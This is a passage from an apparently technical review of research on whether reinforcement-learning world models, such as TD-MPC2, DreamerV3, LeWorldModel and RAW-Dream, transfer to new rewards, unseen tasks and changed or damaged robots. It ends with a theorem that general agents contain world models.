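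This means an agent's value head could preserve information that its dynamics model has lost. But learned values are never exact, and using the information for a new reward requires a separate extraction step. In a continuous reaching task, Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on four goals rather than one before extracting a model that could plan for new goals.

### Thirty tasks

The three systems are very simple, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the consistency test on a released TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters. This model had learned 30 control tasks jointly from physical states, so it is not a single-reward model. The test covered only tasks it had been trained on.

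Across the 30 tasks, reward and consistency after 30 steps were uncorrelated (Spearman −0.11, p = 0.56). Most walker tasks had nearly the maximum reward and a consistency score close to zero. Consistency tended to be lower for robots with more complex states (Spearman −0.53, p = 0.0026), even though the model didn't have to infer those states from images.

The lack of correlation means that an agent's reward on its training tasks is a poor guide to the accuracy of its rollouts. Accuracy may still matter for control, because the tasks differ in many other ways, including how far ahead an agent has to plan, and these differences could hide a benefit within each task.

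### Is the reward responsible?

Low scores for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 in the main consistency results could reflect unfamiliar situations, since the test data came from random actions and both models had trained on data from their own improving policies. LeWorldModel had an advantage because half of its training episodes came from the same random policy as the test data.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider checked whether random test data explained the poor scores by testing each model on episodes from its own controller. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 scored no higher than before, and in some cases lower. Only LeWorldModel improved, and only on the reaching task from images, where consistency levelled off at about 70% instead of collapsing within a few steps. Random test data therefore don't explain the poor scores of the reward-trained models. The lower scores don't necessarily mean larger errors, because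 a good controller keeps the system in a narrow range of states. R² measures error relative to the variation in the data, so the same error can produce a lower score.

LeWorldModel's results suggest that training on reward isn't the main reason the models predict badly. LeWorldModel never trained on reward, but its velocity error from images was about the same as that of the other two models, and it failed to swing up the pole. On the reaching task, where plans can be short, the researchers' copies of LeWorldModel succeeded 81.5% of the time under the original goal-image test.

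A further experiment tested whether a model can fail because information is hard to use rather than missing. The researchers scrambled the cart and pole's physical state with a fixed nonlinear function that preserved all the information, then trained new models on the scrambled state. LeWorldModel solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three. Camera images also present the physical state in a complicated form, so a reward-free model can fail even when its input contains everything it needs.

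TD-MPC2's frozen dynamics scored higher than LeWorldModel on the cart and pole, both from states (about 900 against 757) and from images (400 against 151). The comparison isn't fair, because TD-MPC2's planner evaluated 9,000 action sequences for each decision and LeWorldModel's evaluated at most 2,000. The models also had different architectures and training data. But the results don't suggest that leaving out the reward made a model easier to reuse.

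These results also don't show that training on one reward is harmless. Balancing a pole depends on nearly every part of the physical state, so training on that reward was unlikely to make TD-MPC2 discard much information. The planning test also kept the original goals, so the training data covered the states the planner needed. A stronger test would freeze the same dynamics and give the agent a task it had never practised, such as parking the cart at one end of the track with the pole hanging down. It would also add an object that was irrelevant to the first reward but essential to the second.

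## Evidence from multi-task and pretrained models

Training one model on many rewards at once falls between single-reward and reward-free training. Under value equivalence, each extra task adds value functions that the model has to get right, so the model is more likely to keep the information a new task needs, though this is not guaranteed. For example, if a robot arm at a desk trains on 70 tasks that all involve the mug or the drawer, none of those rewards requires its model to record whether the lamp is lit.

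### One model for 80 tasks

Hansen and colleagues trained versions of TD-MPC2 on 80 simulated tasks, using 545 million transitions from the stored experience of 240 single-task agents. To tell the tasks apart, the model learns a vector e for each one, called a task embedding, and every component receives it:

z = h(x, e), z′ = d(z, a, e), r = R(z, a, e)

The encoder and dynamics therefore depend on the task, as the reward head does. Two tasks with the same robot can have different latent dynamics, even though the physics is identical. Tasks with similar robots and objects tended to have similar embeddings even when their goals differed, which suggests that the model shared some knowledge of dynamics across tasks. But a new task has no embedding, so replacing the reward head is not enough to adapt the model.

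The average score rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. The training data covered all 80 tasks, so these scores measure how many known tasks one network can handle, not transfer. In the 30-task TD-MPC2 model, rewards on training tasks were uncorrelated with rollout consistency, so high rewards don't show that the dynamics are accurate.

Other multi-task results have the same limitation. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares a single agent, ScaleZero, with 26 agents that each specialise in one Atari game. ScaleZero had a higher mean score but a lower median. The paper describes the higher mean as positive knowledge transfer, but this is transfer among the 26 training games, with no game held out. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) also aims to scale up multi-task learning, using modular latent dynamics.

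### Ten held-out tasks

To test transfer, Hansen and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter model on 70 of the tasks and held out the other 10. They then fine-tuned the whole model on each held-out task for 20,000 steps, starting with no stored data. That is 20 episodes on a control task or 100 on a Meta-World task. The fine-tuned agents scored about twice as high as agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps.

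The new tasks were fairly close to the old ones. Five used familiar robots with new rewards. For example, the model had already learned to make the walker walk forward and run backward, and the new task was to make it run forward. The other five used the familiar Meta-World arm for tasks such as locking a door or closing a box.

The researchers also chose each new task's starting embedding by hand, copying it from a similar training task. Walker Run started from Walker Walk, and Door Lock from Door Open. They didn't try other pairings, so some of the gain may come from their knowledge of which tasks were alike.

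The benefit varied between tasks. Hansen and colleagues suspect that it depends on how similar the tasks are and how well the pretrained agent performs the source task. Because they fine-tuned every component, the twofold gain doesn't show whether the transfer came from the encoder, dynamics, value head or policy.

### Reusing dynamics and control separately

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, split the model into two parts and adapted it to the same 10 tasks. Their method, MACR, selects the starting embeddings automatically. The agent first explores each new task briefly at random and records the rewards. It then searches the 70 old embeddings for the one that best predicts the next latent states, and separately for the one that best predicts rewards and values:

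e_dyn = argmin_e L_dyn(e)

e_ctrl = argmin_e [β_R L_R(e) + β_Q L_Q(e)]

Each L is a prediction error on the exploration data, and the constants β_R and β_Q weight the reward and value errors. The encoder and dynamics use e_dyn, while the reward head, value head and policy use e_ctrl. For Hopper Hop, the agent selected the dynamics of Hopper Stand and the control of Hopper Hop Backwards.

Before any weights changed, MACR scored higher than the other adaptation methods tested. The agent had already acted in the new environment and observed its rewards, so this is few-shot transfer with very little interaction, although Shen and colleagues call it zero-shot.

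The agent then practised all 10 tasks together, with 100,000 steps on each. The table shows the final scores, with standard deviations.

| Embeddings reused | Score on the 10 new tasks |
|---|---|
| Separate ones for dynamics and control | 73.41 ± 6.88 |
| One, chosen by its dynamics error | 70.64 ± 2.47 |
| None | 67.35 ± 6.60 |
| One, chosen by its reward and value errors | 65.82 ± 4.51 |

Matching the dynamics seems more useful than matching the reward, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. All the competing methods also started from pretrained models, so the experiment doesn't show how much MACR gains over training from scratch.

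Hopper Hop remained difficult. The pretrained model scored only 0.47 out of 1 on Hopper Stand and 0.22 on Hopper Hop Backwards, so it had learned little that could transfer. This fits Hansen and colleagues' suspicion that poor performance on the source task limits transfer.

Shen and colleagues also measured how well the adapted model still performed its original 70 tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved 35% of the original score. A method that penalises changes to important weights preserved 86% but learned the new tasks poorly. MACR preserved 93.5%. It stores the best recordings from each old task and trains the adapted model to match the original model's outputs on them. It also factors selected weight matrices as W = UΣVᵀ, then keeps U and V fixed and trains only the matrix between them. Without the stored recordings, the score on the old tasks fell from 43 to 17.

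A fine-tuning result can therefore show that a model is a good starting point for a new task without showing that it works for both the old reward and the new one.

### Two hundred tasks and unfamiliar images

Newt, the successor to TD-MPC2, also combines planning with policy and value learning. Its developers assembled MMBench, a set of 200 simulated environments. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) expanded MMBench into a dataset of 427 hours of video covering 210 tasks. The paper used 200 of these tasks for pretraining and held out the other 10.

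Hansen and Wang's 350-million-parameter model largely follows the design of Dreamer 4, a 2025 world model for datasets in which only a small share of the recordings have action and reward labels. They first trained an image encoder and decoder, then froze those weights and trained a separate dynamics model to predict how the encoded images change after each action. Neither stage of pretraining used reward labels. They later added a reward head that takes a written description of the task as input, and let its gradients change the dynamics model, so the final model is not strictly reward-free.

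They tested the model on the held-out tasks by planning 32 steps ahead, before and after fine-tuning it on new recordings. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a random policy scores 0.118.

| New recordings for fine-tuning | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| 50 episodes per task with no movement commands | 0.163 |
| 50 episodes per task of random actions | 0.228 |
| 50 episodes per task of curiosity-driven exploration | 0.325 |
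| 50 episodes per task from an expert policy | 0.362 |
| 50 episodes per task of human play | 0.362 |
| All of the above | 0.390 |

The pretrained model transferred to some extent without new data, since it scored more than twice as high as random actions. But the comparison includes no model trained from scratch on the same 50 episodes, so it doesn't show how much pretraining contributed after fine-tuning. Each score averages only three episodes per task, which makes the smaller gaps unreliable.

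Fine-tuning on random actions seems to have lowered the score, even though it made the predicted videos much more accurate. Hansen and Wang point out that random actions may cover few of the situations that matter for a task.

The encoder and decoder reconstructed unfamiliar scenes badly, scoring 17 decibels on new tasks compared with 38 on familiar ones. This means the squared error was roughly 120 times larger on new tasks. In a new maze, for example, the model could show the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. A planner would then look for a route through the wrong maze, even if the dynamics were accurate.

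Fine-tuning only the dynamics hardly improved the predicted videos, but also fine-tuning the encoder and decoder largely fixed them. An existing image encoder trained on far more data reconstructed images from familiar and unfamiliar tasks equally well. Broad visual pretraining might therefore reduce the need to retrain the encoder, but Hansen and Wang tested this only on image quality, not on control.

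### Pretraining on unlabelled recordings

Zhao and colleagues' method, first named Generalist World Model Pre-Training, uses no reward in pretraining. They held out no tasks in their Meta-World tests, so their DeepMind Control Suite experiments provide better evidence of transfer. In those experiments, curiosity-driven agents with no task information collected 10,000 recordings with five robots.

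One 280-million-parameter model learns from all five. Robots with fewer joints have shorter action vectors, so the researchers pad these with zeros to give all the vectors the same format. For each task, the agent keeps training the world model and learns a new reward head, policy and value head.

In the paper's first version, the method beat DreamerV3 trained from scratch on 19 of 22 control tasks after 150,000 samples of practice. The gain depended heavily on the robot. Across six quadruped tasks, the method's average return was 873, compared with 176 for DreamerV3. Across five cheetah tasks, it was 502 compared with 400, and on Cheetah Run the pretrained agent did worse than DreamerV3 (526 against 621). These results are for the full method, which reuses old recordings during practice.

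In another experiment, the quadruped learned to stand, walk, run, jump, roll and roll fast, one after another, with 300,000 steps per task. The pretrained agent used a smaller model trained beforehand only on quadruped data. The comparison agent used PackNet, which carries over a policy network and protects the weights used for earlier tasks. It reached 20–60% of the pretrained agent's returns. This is a useful test of one robot under several rewards, but the two agents differ in kind as well as in what they transfer.

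Pretraining on more varied data doesn't necessarily help much. Zhao and colleagues also report that a pretrained DreamerV3 and iVideoGPT, a video-prediction model, did only slightly better than agents trained from scratch, even though both had learned from a wide range of robot manipulation recordings.

### How RAW-Dream works

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* presents RAW-Dream, which can train a policy on new tasks without updating its world model at all. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The pipeline has five steps:

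1. The researchers turn a pretrained video generator into a world model by training it on recordings of a simulated robot attempting 90 tasks with noisy actions.
2. The policy, which has already learned from demonstrations of those 90 tasks, copies one demonstration of each new task.
3. Starting from a real image, the policy makes eight attempts at a task inside the world model.
4. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, acts as the judge. It watches each imagined video and classifies it as a success or a failure. It gives five answers per video, and at least four must be "success" for the attempt to earn a reward of 1.
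5. The policy learns to favour the actions from successful attempts.

The update in step 5 compares each attempt with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat the attempt's actions if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the method discards the group because it has no mix of successes and failures to compare.

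An imagined success can also be an error in the world model's prediction. The video generator starts from random noise, so RAW-Dream replays the actions of each apparent success with different noise. If the judge classifies the second video as a failure, the attempt doesn't count towards the policy update. For example, the same actions might land a bowl on a plate in one video and miss it in the other.

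### RAW-Dream's results on unseen tasks

The test used four groups of 10 tasks that the world model had not been trained on. The groups involved new arrangements (Spatial), new objects (Object), new goals (Goal) and longer sequences of actions (Long). The table gives success rates after each kind of further training, which always started from the policy trained to imitate one demonstration per task.

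| Further training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 46.4% | 52.2% | 20.2% | 43.4% |
| Imagination, frozen world model | 65.8% | 47.2% | 60.2% | 35.8% | 52.3% |
| Imagination, model also trained on the 10 demonstrations | 73.2% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 36.6% | 57.1% |
| Imagination, model fine-tuned on 500 new attempts | 82.0% | 79.8% | 63.4% | 38.6% | 66.0% |
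| Real simulator, about 500 attempts | 58.4% | 60.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% | 47.9% |
| Real simulator, about 2,500 attempts | 68.8% | 78.8% | 65.2% | 22.4% | 58.8% |

The frozen model raised average success by 8.9 points with no new data beyond the demonstrations, which is direct evidence that its dynamics were useful for new tasks. The baseline already had a pretrained policy, so the gain cannot be compared with gains over training from scratch.

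Training in the frozen model also beat training on 500 attempts in the real simulator with true rewards, but the comparison is uneven because the simulator-trained policy received only one update from those attempts, while the imagination-trained policies received 20 to 50. Part of the world model's advantage is that it can generate as many attempts as the policy needs.

The simulated training data also came from a policy that had learned 90 tasks, so those tasks influenced the recordings even though the world model's loss didn't depend on them. The physical-robot experiment comes closer to task-free training. Its world model learned from an existing collection of robot recordings and then from about four hours of play, in which a person moved objects around with no set task. After three demonstrations per new task, the policy succeeded in 60 of 120 trials, and training in the frozen world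 model raised this to 86. The object layouts were new, but the play data may have included similar actions. Block stacking improved least, from 12 to 15 successes in 30 trials, which could easily be chance.

### Errors in the judge

When a program computes the reward from the robot's true state, poor transfer usually comes from the world model, the policy or the planner. When a learned judge assigns the reward, its errors are another possible cause. Suppose a robot arm on a desk has to switch on a lamp. The world model might predict that the lamp lights up when the arm has missed the switch, or it might correctly predict a dark lamp that the judge misclassifies as lit. In both cases the policy receives a reward for failing.

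*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* compares different judges using the same frozen world model. Without the second-noise check, training with Qwen3-VL reached an average success rate of 49.4%. Training with Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data that included the test tasks, reached 50.6%. Training with a small video classifier that had seen only the 10 demonstrations reached 31.7%, below the 43.4% the policy achieved before imagination training. A bad judge can therefore make a policy worse even when the world model is good enough to improve it.

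The main limit on the Object tasks was the world model's accuracy, but on the Goal tasks it was probably the judge, Qwen3-VL. Adding the demonstrations to the world model's training made its videos of the Goal tasks more accurate, but success fell slightly, from 60.2% to 58.4%. When the researchers tested Qwen3-VL on real recordings of the Goal tasks, 61% of the attempts it classified as successes were real successes, and it detected only 25% of all real successes.

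But a judge's accuracy on real recordings doesn't fully predict how useful it will be. Robometer was even less accurate than Qwen3-VL on the Goal recordings, yet it led to a higher success rate (61.8% against 56.8%) with the frozen world model and no second-noise check. During training, the judge has to classify imagined videos, which may contain errors that never appear in real ones.

The second-noise check raised Qwen3-VL's average result from 49.4% to 52.3%, with the largest gain on the Long tasks. The check can catch errors that depend on the random noise, but not errors that the world model or the judge makes every time. It covers only apparent successes, so it can't recover real successes that the judge marks as failures.

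A more direct test would run the imagined action sequences in the real environment, then have the judge classify both the real and the imagined videos. If the judge misclassifies the real video, the error is in the judge. If it classifies both correctly but their outcomes differ, the error is in the world model.

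## Experiments where the environment changes too

Robots wear out, move to new rooms and encounter unfamiliar objects. If the environment changes as well as the reward, the encoder or dynamics model may be wrong, and the agent has to correct them before a new reward function is much use.

### Five kinds of change

The right repair depends on which part of the model has become wrong. The table uses the desk arm as an example.

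| Change | Example | What becomes wrong | What new interaction can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The lighting changes | Encoder | Provide images for retraining, though heads that read the old latent states may then fail |
| Layout | The drawer and lamp swap places | Dynamics, if the model has memorised where things are | Correct predictions near the moved objects |
| Objects | A kettle replaces the mug | Encoder and dynamics | Help only if the arm touches the kettle |
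| Physical parameters | The desk becomes slippery | Dynamics | Correct them without reward labels |
| Body | The arm gets a longer gripper | Dynamics, and often the encoder | Relearn the arm's movements, perhaps keeping what the model knows about the desk |

The old policy and value head can become unreliable in all five cases, because they learned to act under the old conditions.

Earlier experiments included some of these changes. Little transferred to unfamiliar objects in Meta-World, but a planner trained on only five mazes could handle new layouts. On the Unsupervised RL Benchmark, pretrained agents coped with delayed actions and altered legs, but they kept training their models throughout.

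### Familiar rules in an unfamiliar room

A new layout should be one of the easier changes, since the rules of movement stay the same. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) tested this in a grid world where the agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. They trained two kinds of agent, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC (the predecessor of TD-MPC2), in one 13 × 13 room for 100,000 steps, then froze them and measured their one-step predictions in three other rooms with the same reward rule. Dyna-Q predicts the next observation directly, while TD-MPC predicts latent states.

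If E is the prediction error in a new situation and E₀ is the average error in the training room, the generalisation gap is

G = log₁₀(E / E₀).

A gap of 1 means the error is ten times as large. For both agents, the gap depended heavily on what they observed. When they received their coordinates and direction, errors grew in the new rooms, especially where the coordinates were far outside the training range. When they received their direction and the distance to the nearest obstacle on each side, predictions were much more stable. Giving them both kinds of information produced results in between.

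The rooms differed in location and layout, so Mesbah and Wu also changed each separately. Shifting the training room by 26 or 39 cells, with every obstacle in the same relative place, increased the errors of the coordinate-based models. The training room covers only about a twelfth of the coordinate range on each axis, so the networks had to extrapolate. Rearranging the obstacles without moving the room also caused errors, but coordinates don't show where obstacles are, so no model with that input could have predicted collisions with the rearranged obstacles.

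The researchers then checked whether TD-MPC's latent states encode direction and position the same way in every room. They trained linear probes (simple networks that predict one quantity from the latent state) in the first room and applied them unchanged in the others. The probes sometimes failed there, most severely when the model relied on coordinates and the room had moved. Latent states for the same local position and direction could also become less similar between rooms. A reward head trained in one room could therefore predict the wrong rewards in another, even if the agent had repaired its dynamics model.

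These models were trained in a single room, so their training didn't require them to separate general rules from local details. The tests also measured prediction error, not success at a task. TD-MPC learns from reward, but that can't fully explain the results, because Dyna-Q showed the same pattern and has no latent state for reward to shape.

### Unfamiliar images

When only the appearance changes, the old dynamics can still be correct, but the encoder has to map the new images to the right latent states. One approach is to train on altered images in advance, as *Dream to Generalize* (2025) does with its encoder and world model, so that unfamiliar visual distractions have less effect. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) did something similar for a small, wheeled lane-following robot. They varied the simulated camera's position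 and angle and altered the lighting and colours of the input images, but trained the decoder to reconstruct the unaltered ones. This encouraged the encoder to ignore the alterations, and the encoder later worked on real camera images without further training.

The other approach is to adapt after the change. *AdaJEPA* (2026) presents a planner that updates its predictor and part of its encoder while it acts. One gradient step per transition recovered much of the planning performance lost to visual and physical changes. The paper concludes that latent world models should keep training after deployment. Updating the encoder is safer when an image specifies the goal than when a fixed reward head does, because the agent can re-encode the image with the updated encoder.

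### Correcting only the dynamics

If the images look the same but actions have different effects, the encoder and reward head can stay frozen. Lanier and colleagues go further and freeze the old dynamics too, adding only a small correction. Their latent state consists of variables that each take one of four values. The old network f gives every value a score, and a new network δ adjusts the scores before the model converts them to probabilities:

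p = softmax(f(z, a) + δ(z, a))

The full version of f also receives the previous prediction. Suppose a variable with two values records whether the mug moves left or right. The old scores are 2 for left and 0 for right, which give an 88% probability of moving left. If someone has wired the motor backwards, a correction of −4 to the score for left reduces that probability to 12%.

Lanier and colleagues trained the original model on four simulated control tasks, using 9 million steps of Plan2Explore data per task. They then added wind or an external torque, or reversed the effects of the actions. For each altered environment, they trained the correction on 40,000 recorded decisions without reward labels and trained a new policy in the corrected model.

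Unadapted agents did poorly. Fine-tuning the dynamics helped in some cases but eventually overfitted to the small dataset. Fine-tuning the whole model, with reward labels, overfitted even sooner. The correction kept its high returns for 3 million updates. This stability matters for physical robots because researchers often can't keep testing them to find the best moment to stop training.

For the lane-following robot, the researchers used 10,000 steps of human driving, or about 17 minutes. The corrected model kept the robot closer to the centre of the lane than the uncorrected one. When the researchers reversed the controls, the corrected model was the only method that could complete a lap.

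Diverse exploration before the change was essential for good transfer. A policy trained only on the original task could miss movements that became important later, such as those needed to push against the wind. The exploration was reward-free, but the model was not, because its loss included task reward.

The new data also contained information about the task. In simulation, they came from an expert that could already perform the task in the altered environment. Data from random actions were only occasionally enough. Although the expert's recordings contain no reward labels, they might cover the wrong part of the environment for a new reward.

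### Learning from the agent's own attempts

In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) removed the need for an expert. They started from LeWorldModel, trained on 3,000 episodes per task, and fitted a reward head afterwards without changing the encoder, so the world model was reward-free. After a physical change, the agent kept acting and updated only its dynamics, using the difference between predicted and observed latent states.

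The tests covered eight changes across Push-T, TwoRoom, Reacher and OGBench-Cube, including rotated controls and delayed actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the frozen model averaged 0.267, while the updated model averaged 0.571 over 500 episodes of adaptation, with a best score of 0.678. The best score is slightly inflated because it uses the highest of ten evaluations for each change, but the average is not. Prediction error over five model steps fell by 83%.

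The method also beat a model-free agent that continued to receive the true reward. On six of the eight changes, the method's best score was close to or slightly above that of a model trained from the start on 3,000 episodes from the altered environment. In a separate test, keeping the updates from one episode to the next raised the best score from 0.289 to 0.729 with the same number of updates.

### Damaged robots

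Freezing the reward head doesn't guarantee that its predictions stay correct. Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, trained DreamerV3 agents on three simulated tasks for 20 million steps each, under varied physical conditions. They then locked a rover's front-right wheel, disabled three of a spacecraft's 12 thrusters, and bent a robot arm's screwdriver mount by 15 degrees.

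Each agent had 60 minutes of interaction to adapt, or 36,000 to 180,000 steps depending on the robot. The researchers updated the dynamics without new rewards, froze the encoder, decoder and reward head, and retrained the policy in imagination.

The original policies failed on all three damaged robots. The reward-free agents recovered quickly at first but then became unstable and lost some of their gains, particularly on the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks. Agents that received the true reward while adapting did better in every case and came close to agents retrained from scratch. In another experiment where the agent still received reward, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) halved the gear ratio of one joint on a simulated walker. After fine-tuning, the walker earned only slightly less reward than before.

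Orsula and colleagues think the latent states drifted away from those the reward head was trained on. This is possible in DreamerV3 because the dynamics model computes a recurrent state that both the encoder and the reward head take as input. Updating the dynamics therefore changes their inputs, even when their own weights are fixed. The encoders used by Lanier and by Zhang depend only on the current observation, so their latent states keep the same meaning. This may explain why their repairs lasted longer, though nobody has compared the designs on the same task.

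### Remembering the changed environment

An agent can also adapt without changing any weights. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, give the model a memory M of its own recent experience. Each entry records a few latent states and actions, the outcome, and how far the original model's prediction was from that outcome. A network R, called the reader, summarises the entries in a code e, which the dynamics model P uses alongside the recent history h:

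e = R(M), ẑₜ₊₁ = P(hₜ, e)

If the desk arm keeps drifting left of where its commands should send it, the code can represent that drift, and the planner can aim further right. The model learns to use the code by training on recordings from thousands of environments with different friction, damping, delays and controls. The encoder stays frozen.

Pinon and colleagues tested the method under 82 conditions in three environments, with 150 episodes per condition. The table shows success rates on Push-T with LeWorldModel as the base. "New kinds" are physical changes that never appeared in training, such as a tilted table.

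| Model | Within training range | Outside range | New kinds | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeWorldModel | 64.9% | 54.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% |
| Trained on many environments, no memory | 56.3% | 50.3% | 66.5% | 32.0% |
| The same, with *AdaJEPA* updates | 55.0% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 30.0% |
| Memory from a different environment | 58.1% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Memory cleared after every episode | 67.9% | 59.8% | 75.2% | 42.0% |
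| Full memory | 86.3% | 72.3% | 84.5% | 53.2% |

Varied training data alone made the planner worse. Without information about which environment it is in, a model averages outcomes across environments. For example, if a command moves the arm left in half the environments and right in the other half, the average prediction is no movement. Memory solves this by identifying the current environment, and the first episode provides most of the benefit. In a test of four physical changes, the error in predicting where a pushed block would stop fell from 31 pixels with no memory to 12 after one episode and 10 after 150.

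Training the Push-T model with the true physical parameters helped it. Without them, success outside the training range was 65.7%, still well above the 50.3% without memory. But on OGBench-Cube with the same base model, success on new kinds of change was lower with memory (61.4%) than without it (66.4%).

Old memories can also mislead an agent when the environment changes again. When Pinon and colleagues changed the physics every 25 episodes, an agent that used only its last 50 transitions succeeded 66.3% of the time, 9.6 percentage points more than one that used its full memory. They leave changes in appearance to future work.

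Pinon and colleagues' results for weight updates look much worse than Zhang's. Even a version that kept its updates and trained on all its stored transitions reached only 48.8% outside the training range. But that version changed only the last part of the dynamics model and had at most 150 episodes, while Zhang's agents updated the whole dynamics model over 500 episodes. Zhang's code was not public, so Pinon and colleagues couldn't compare the two methods directly.

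### A new body

A larger change to the body leaves less of the model to reuse. *BRICKS-WM* freezes its background dynamics after one task and also tests them with different robots. The model gives the robot and the background separate latent states. A small set of signals describes how the robot affects the background, so the background module never receives the robot's own state or actions. For a new robot, the agent learns new body dynamics, a new reward head, a new policy and a small adapter for the signals.

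The table shows average returns after 500,000 steps on the new task. The last two rows are agents trained from scratch.

| Source of the background | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Hopper Hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | – | 746 | 722 | 321 |
| Walker Run | 940 | – | 566 | 97 |
| Cheetah Run | 780 | 318 | – | 249 |
| Hopper Hop | 653 | 309 | 598 | – |
| None (DreamerV3) | 958 | 636 | 821 | 281 |
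| None (TD-MPC2) | 952 | 662 | 455 | 194 |

Ten of the transfers change the robot. Only one, from Walker Walk to Hopper Hop, beats DreamerV3, and its 40-point lead is small compared with the variation between runs. Five of the ten beat TD-MPC2. Reuse works much better between the two walker tasks, which have the same robot.

The frozen module may also contain little that a new robot needs. The background in these tasks is mostly a floor, and changing one of the signals made the floor move up and down in the predicted images. An experiment with movable objects would be more informative, but *BRICKS-WM* assumes that the background does not directly affect the robot's dynamics. That assumption is a poor fit for an arm pushing against a heavy drawer.

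### Changing the reward as well

Most of these repairs kept the original task. Lanier, Zhang and Orsula all reused the old reward head, so their results show that an agent can recover a skill after a physical change, but not that the repaired model would work with a different reward. The new data may be too narrow for a different reward because they came mainly from attempts at the old task.

LeMémoire provides some evidence of wider reuse. Its memory contains no goals, and the agent used the same memory for 150 pairs of starting points and goal images, but every task was to match an image. *BRICKS-WM* changed the reward function, but its agents then trained with the new reward for 500,000 steps.

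Rigter and colleagues tested new rewards in new environments with no further interaction. During reward-free exploration, their method, WAKER, uses disagreement to estimate the model's error in each training environment. It then chooses 80% of its training environments with a preference for those with the largest estimated errors, and picks the rest at random. This preference follows from their bound on regret across many environments, which depends on the environment with the largest error.

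The researchers tested policies for several rewards on steeper terrain, on stairs, or with one more block than any training environment had. The table compares WAKER with choosing every training environment at random. Both explored with Plan2Explore, and each score is an average over the rewards.

| Test environment | Random choice | WAKER |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks, one extra block | 0.33 | 0.53 |
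| Pushing blocks with a car, one extra block | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Walker, steeper terrain | 603 | 660 |
| Hopper, steeper terrain | 260 | 322 |

Training only on the most difficult environment prepared the walker well for steeper terrain, with a score of 665, but led to poor results on stairs. The new environments were fairly similar to the old ones, since the robots and kinds of object stayed the same.

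## Evidence on whether general agents hold a reusable model

Researchers built world models into most of the agents in the earlier experiments. A general agent, one that can pursue many goals, may have no separate model, only a policy that chooses an action for each goal and situation. Theorists have investigated whether such a policy must still contain a model of the environment. Other researchers have tested whether large language models can learn how an unfamiliar environment works and use that knowledge for a new task.

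### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, the dynamics of its environment can be inferred from its policy. The proof assumes that the environment has fixed dynamics and a finite number of states, that the agent observes the state fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out irreversible changes, such as a mug breaking.

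The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these simple goals, and its depth is the number of goals in the list. A composite goal is a choice between sequential goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

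The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. For every composite goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

If an agent meets this condition for some n greater than 1, anyone who can query its policy can estimate each transition probability P. The estimate P̂ satisfies

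|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose the desk lamp has a worn switch, and pressing it lights the lamp 70% of the time. To recover this number, an experimenter gives the arm a composite goal with two options:

- Move left first. Then press the switch ten times, turning the lamp off after each success, and light the lamp at most r times.
- Move right first. Then do the same, but light the lamp more than r times.

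The arm's first move commits it to an option before it has pressed the switch. The table shows each option's chance of success.

| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal agent changes its first move between r = 6 and r = 7. This happens only if the switch works between about 64% and 74% of the time, so the experimenter learns the probability fairly accurately without watching any presses. More presses would narrow the range.

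The agent doesn't have to be perfect. At r = 7, choosing the worse option would cut its chance of success by 38%, so an agent with δ = 0.2 can't make that mistake. It can choose wrongly only when the two options are almost equally likely to succeed, and these errors make the switching point less precise.

Ten presses correspond to a depth of 21, because each press adds two items to the list (the press and its result) and the first move adds one. For a perfect agent, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate, since an agent with δ = 0.9 at depth 201 has the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 21.

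The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event happens 1% of the time, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is also about 1 percentage point, so the agent's model might omit the event entirely. That could matter a great deal if a new reward penalised the event.

### One-step goals and single rewards

At depth one, the bound has a zero in its denominator and gives no information. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices in this case. If every goal has to come true immediately after the agent's first action, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Suppose one switch lights the lamp 70% of the time and another 30%. The best policy presses the first switch, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 99% and 1%, or 2% and 1%.

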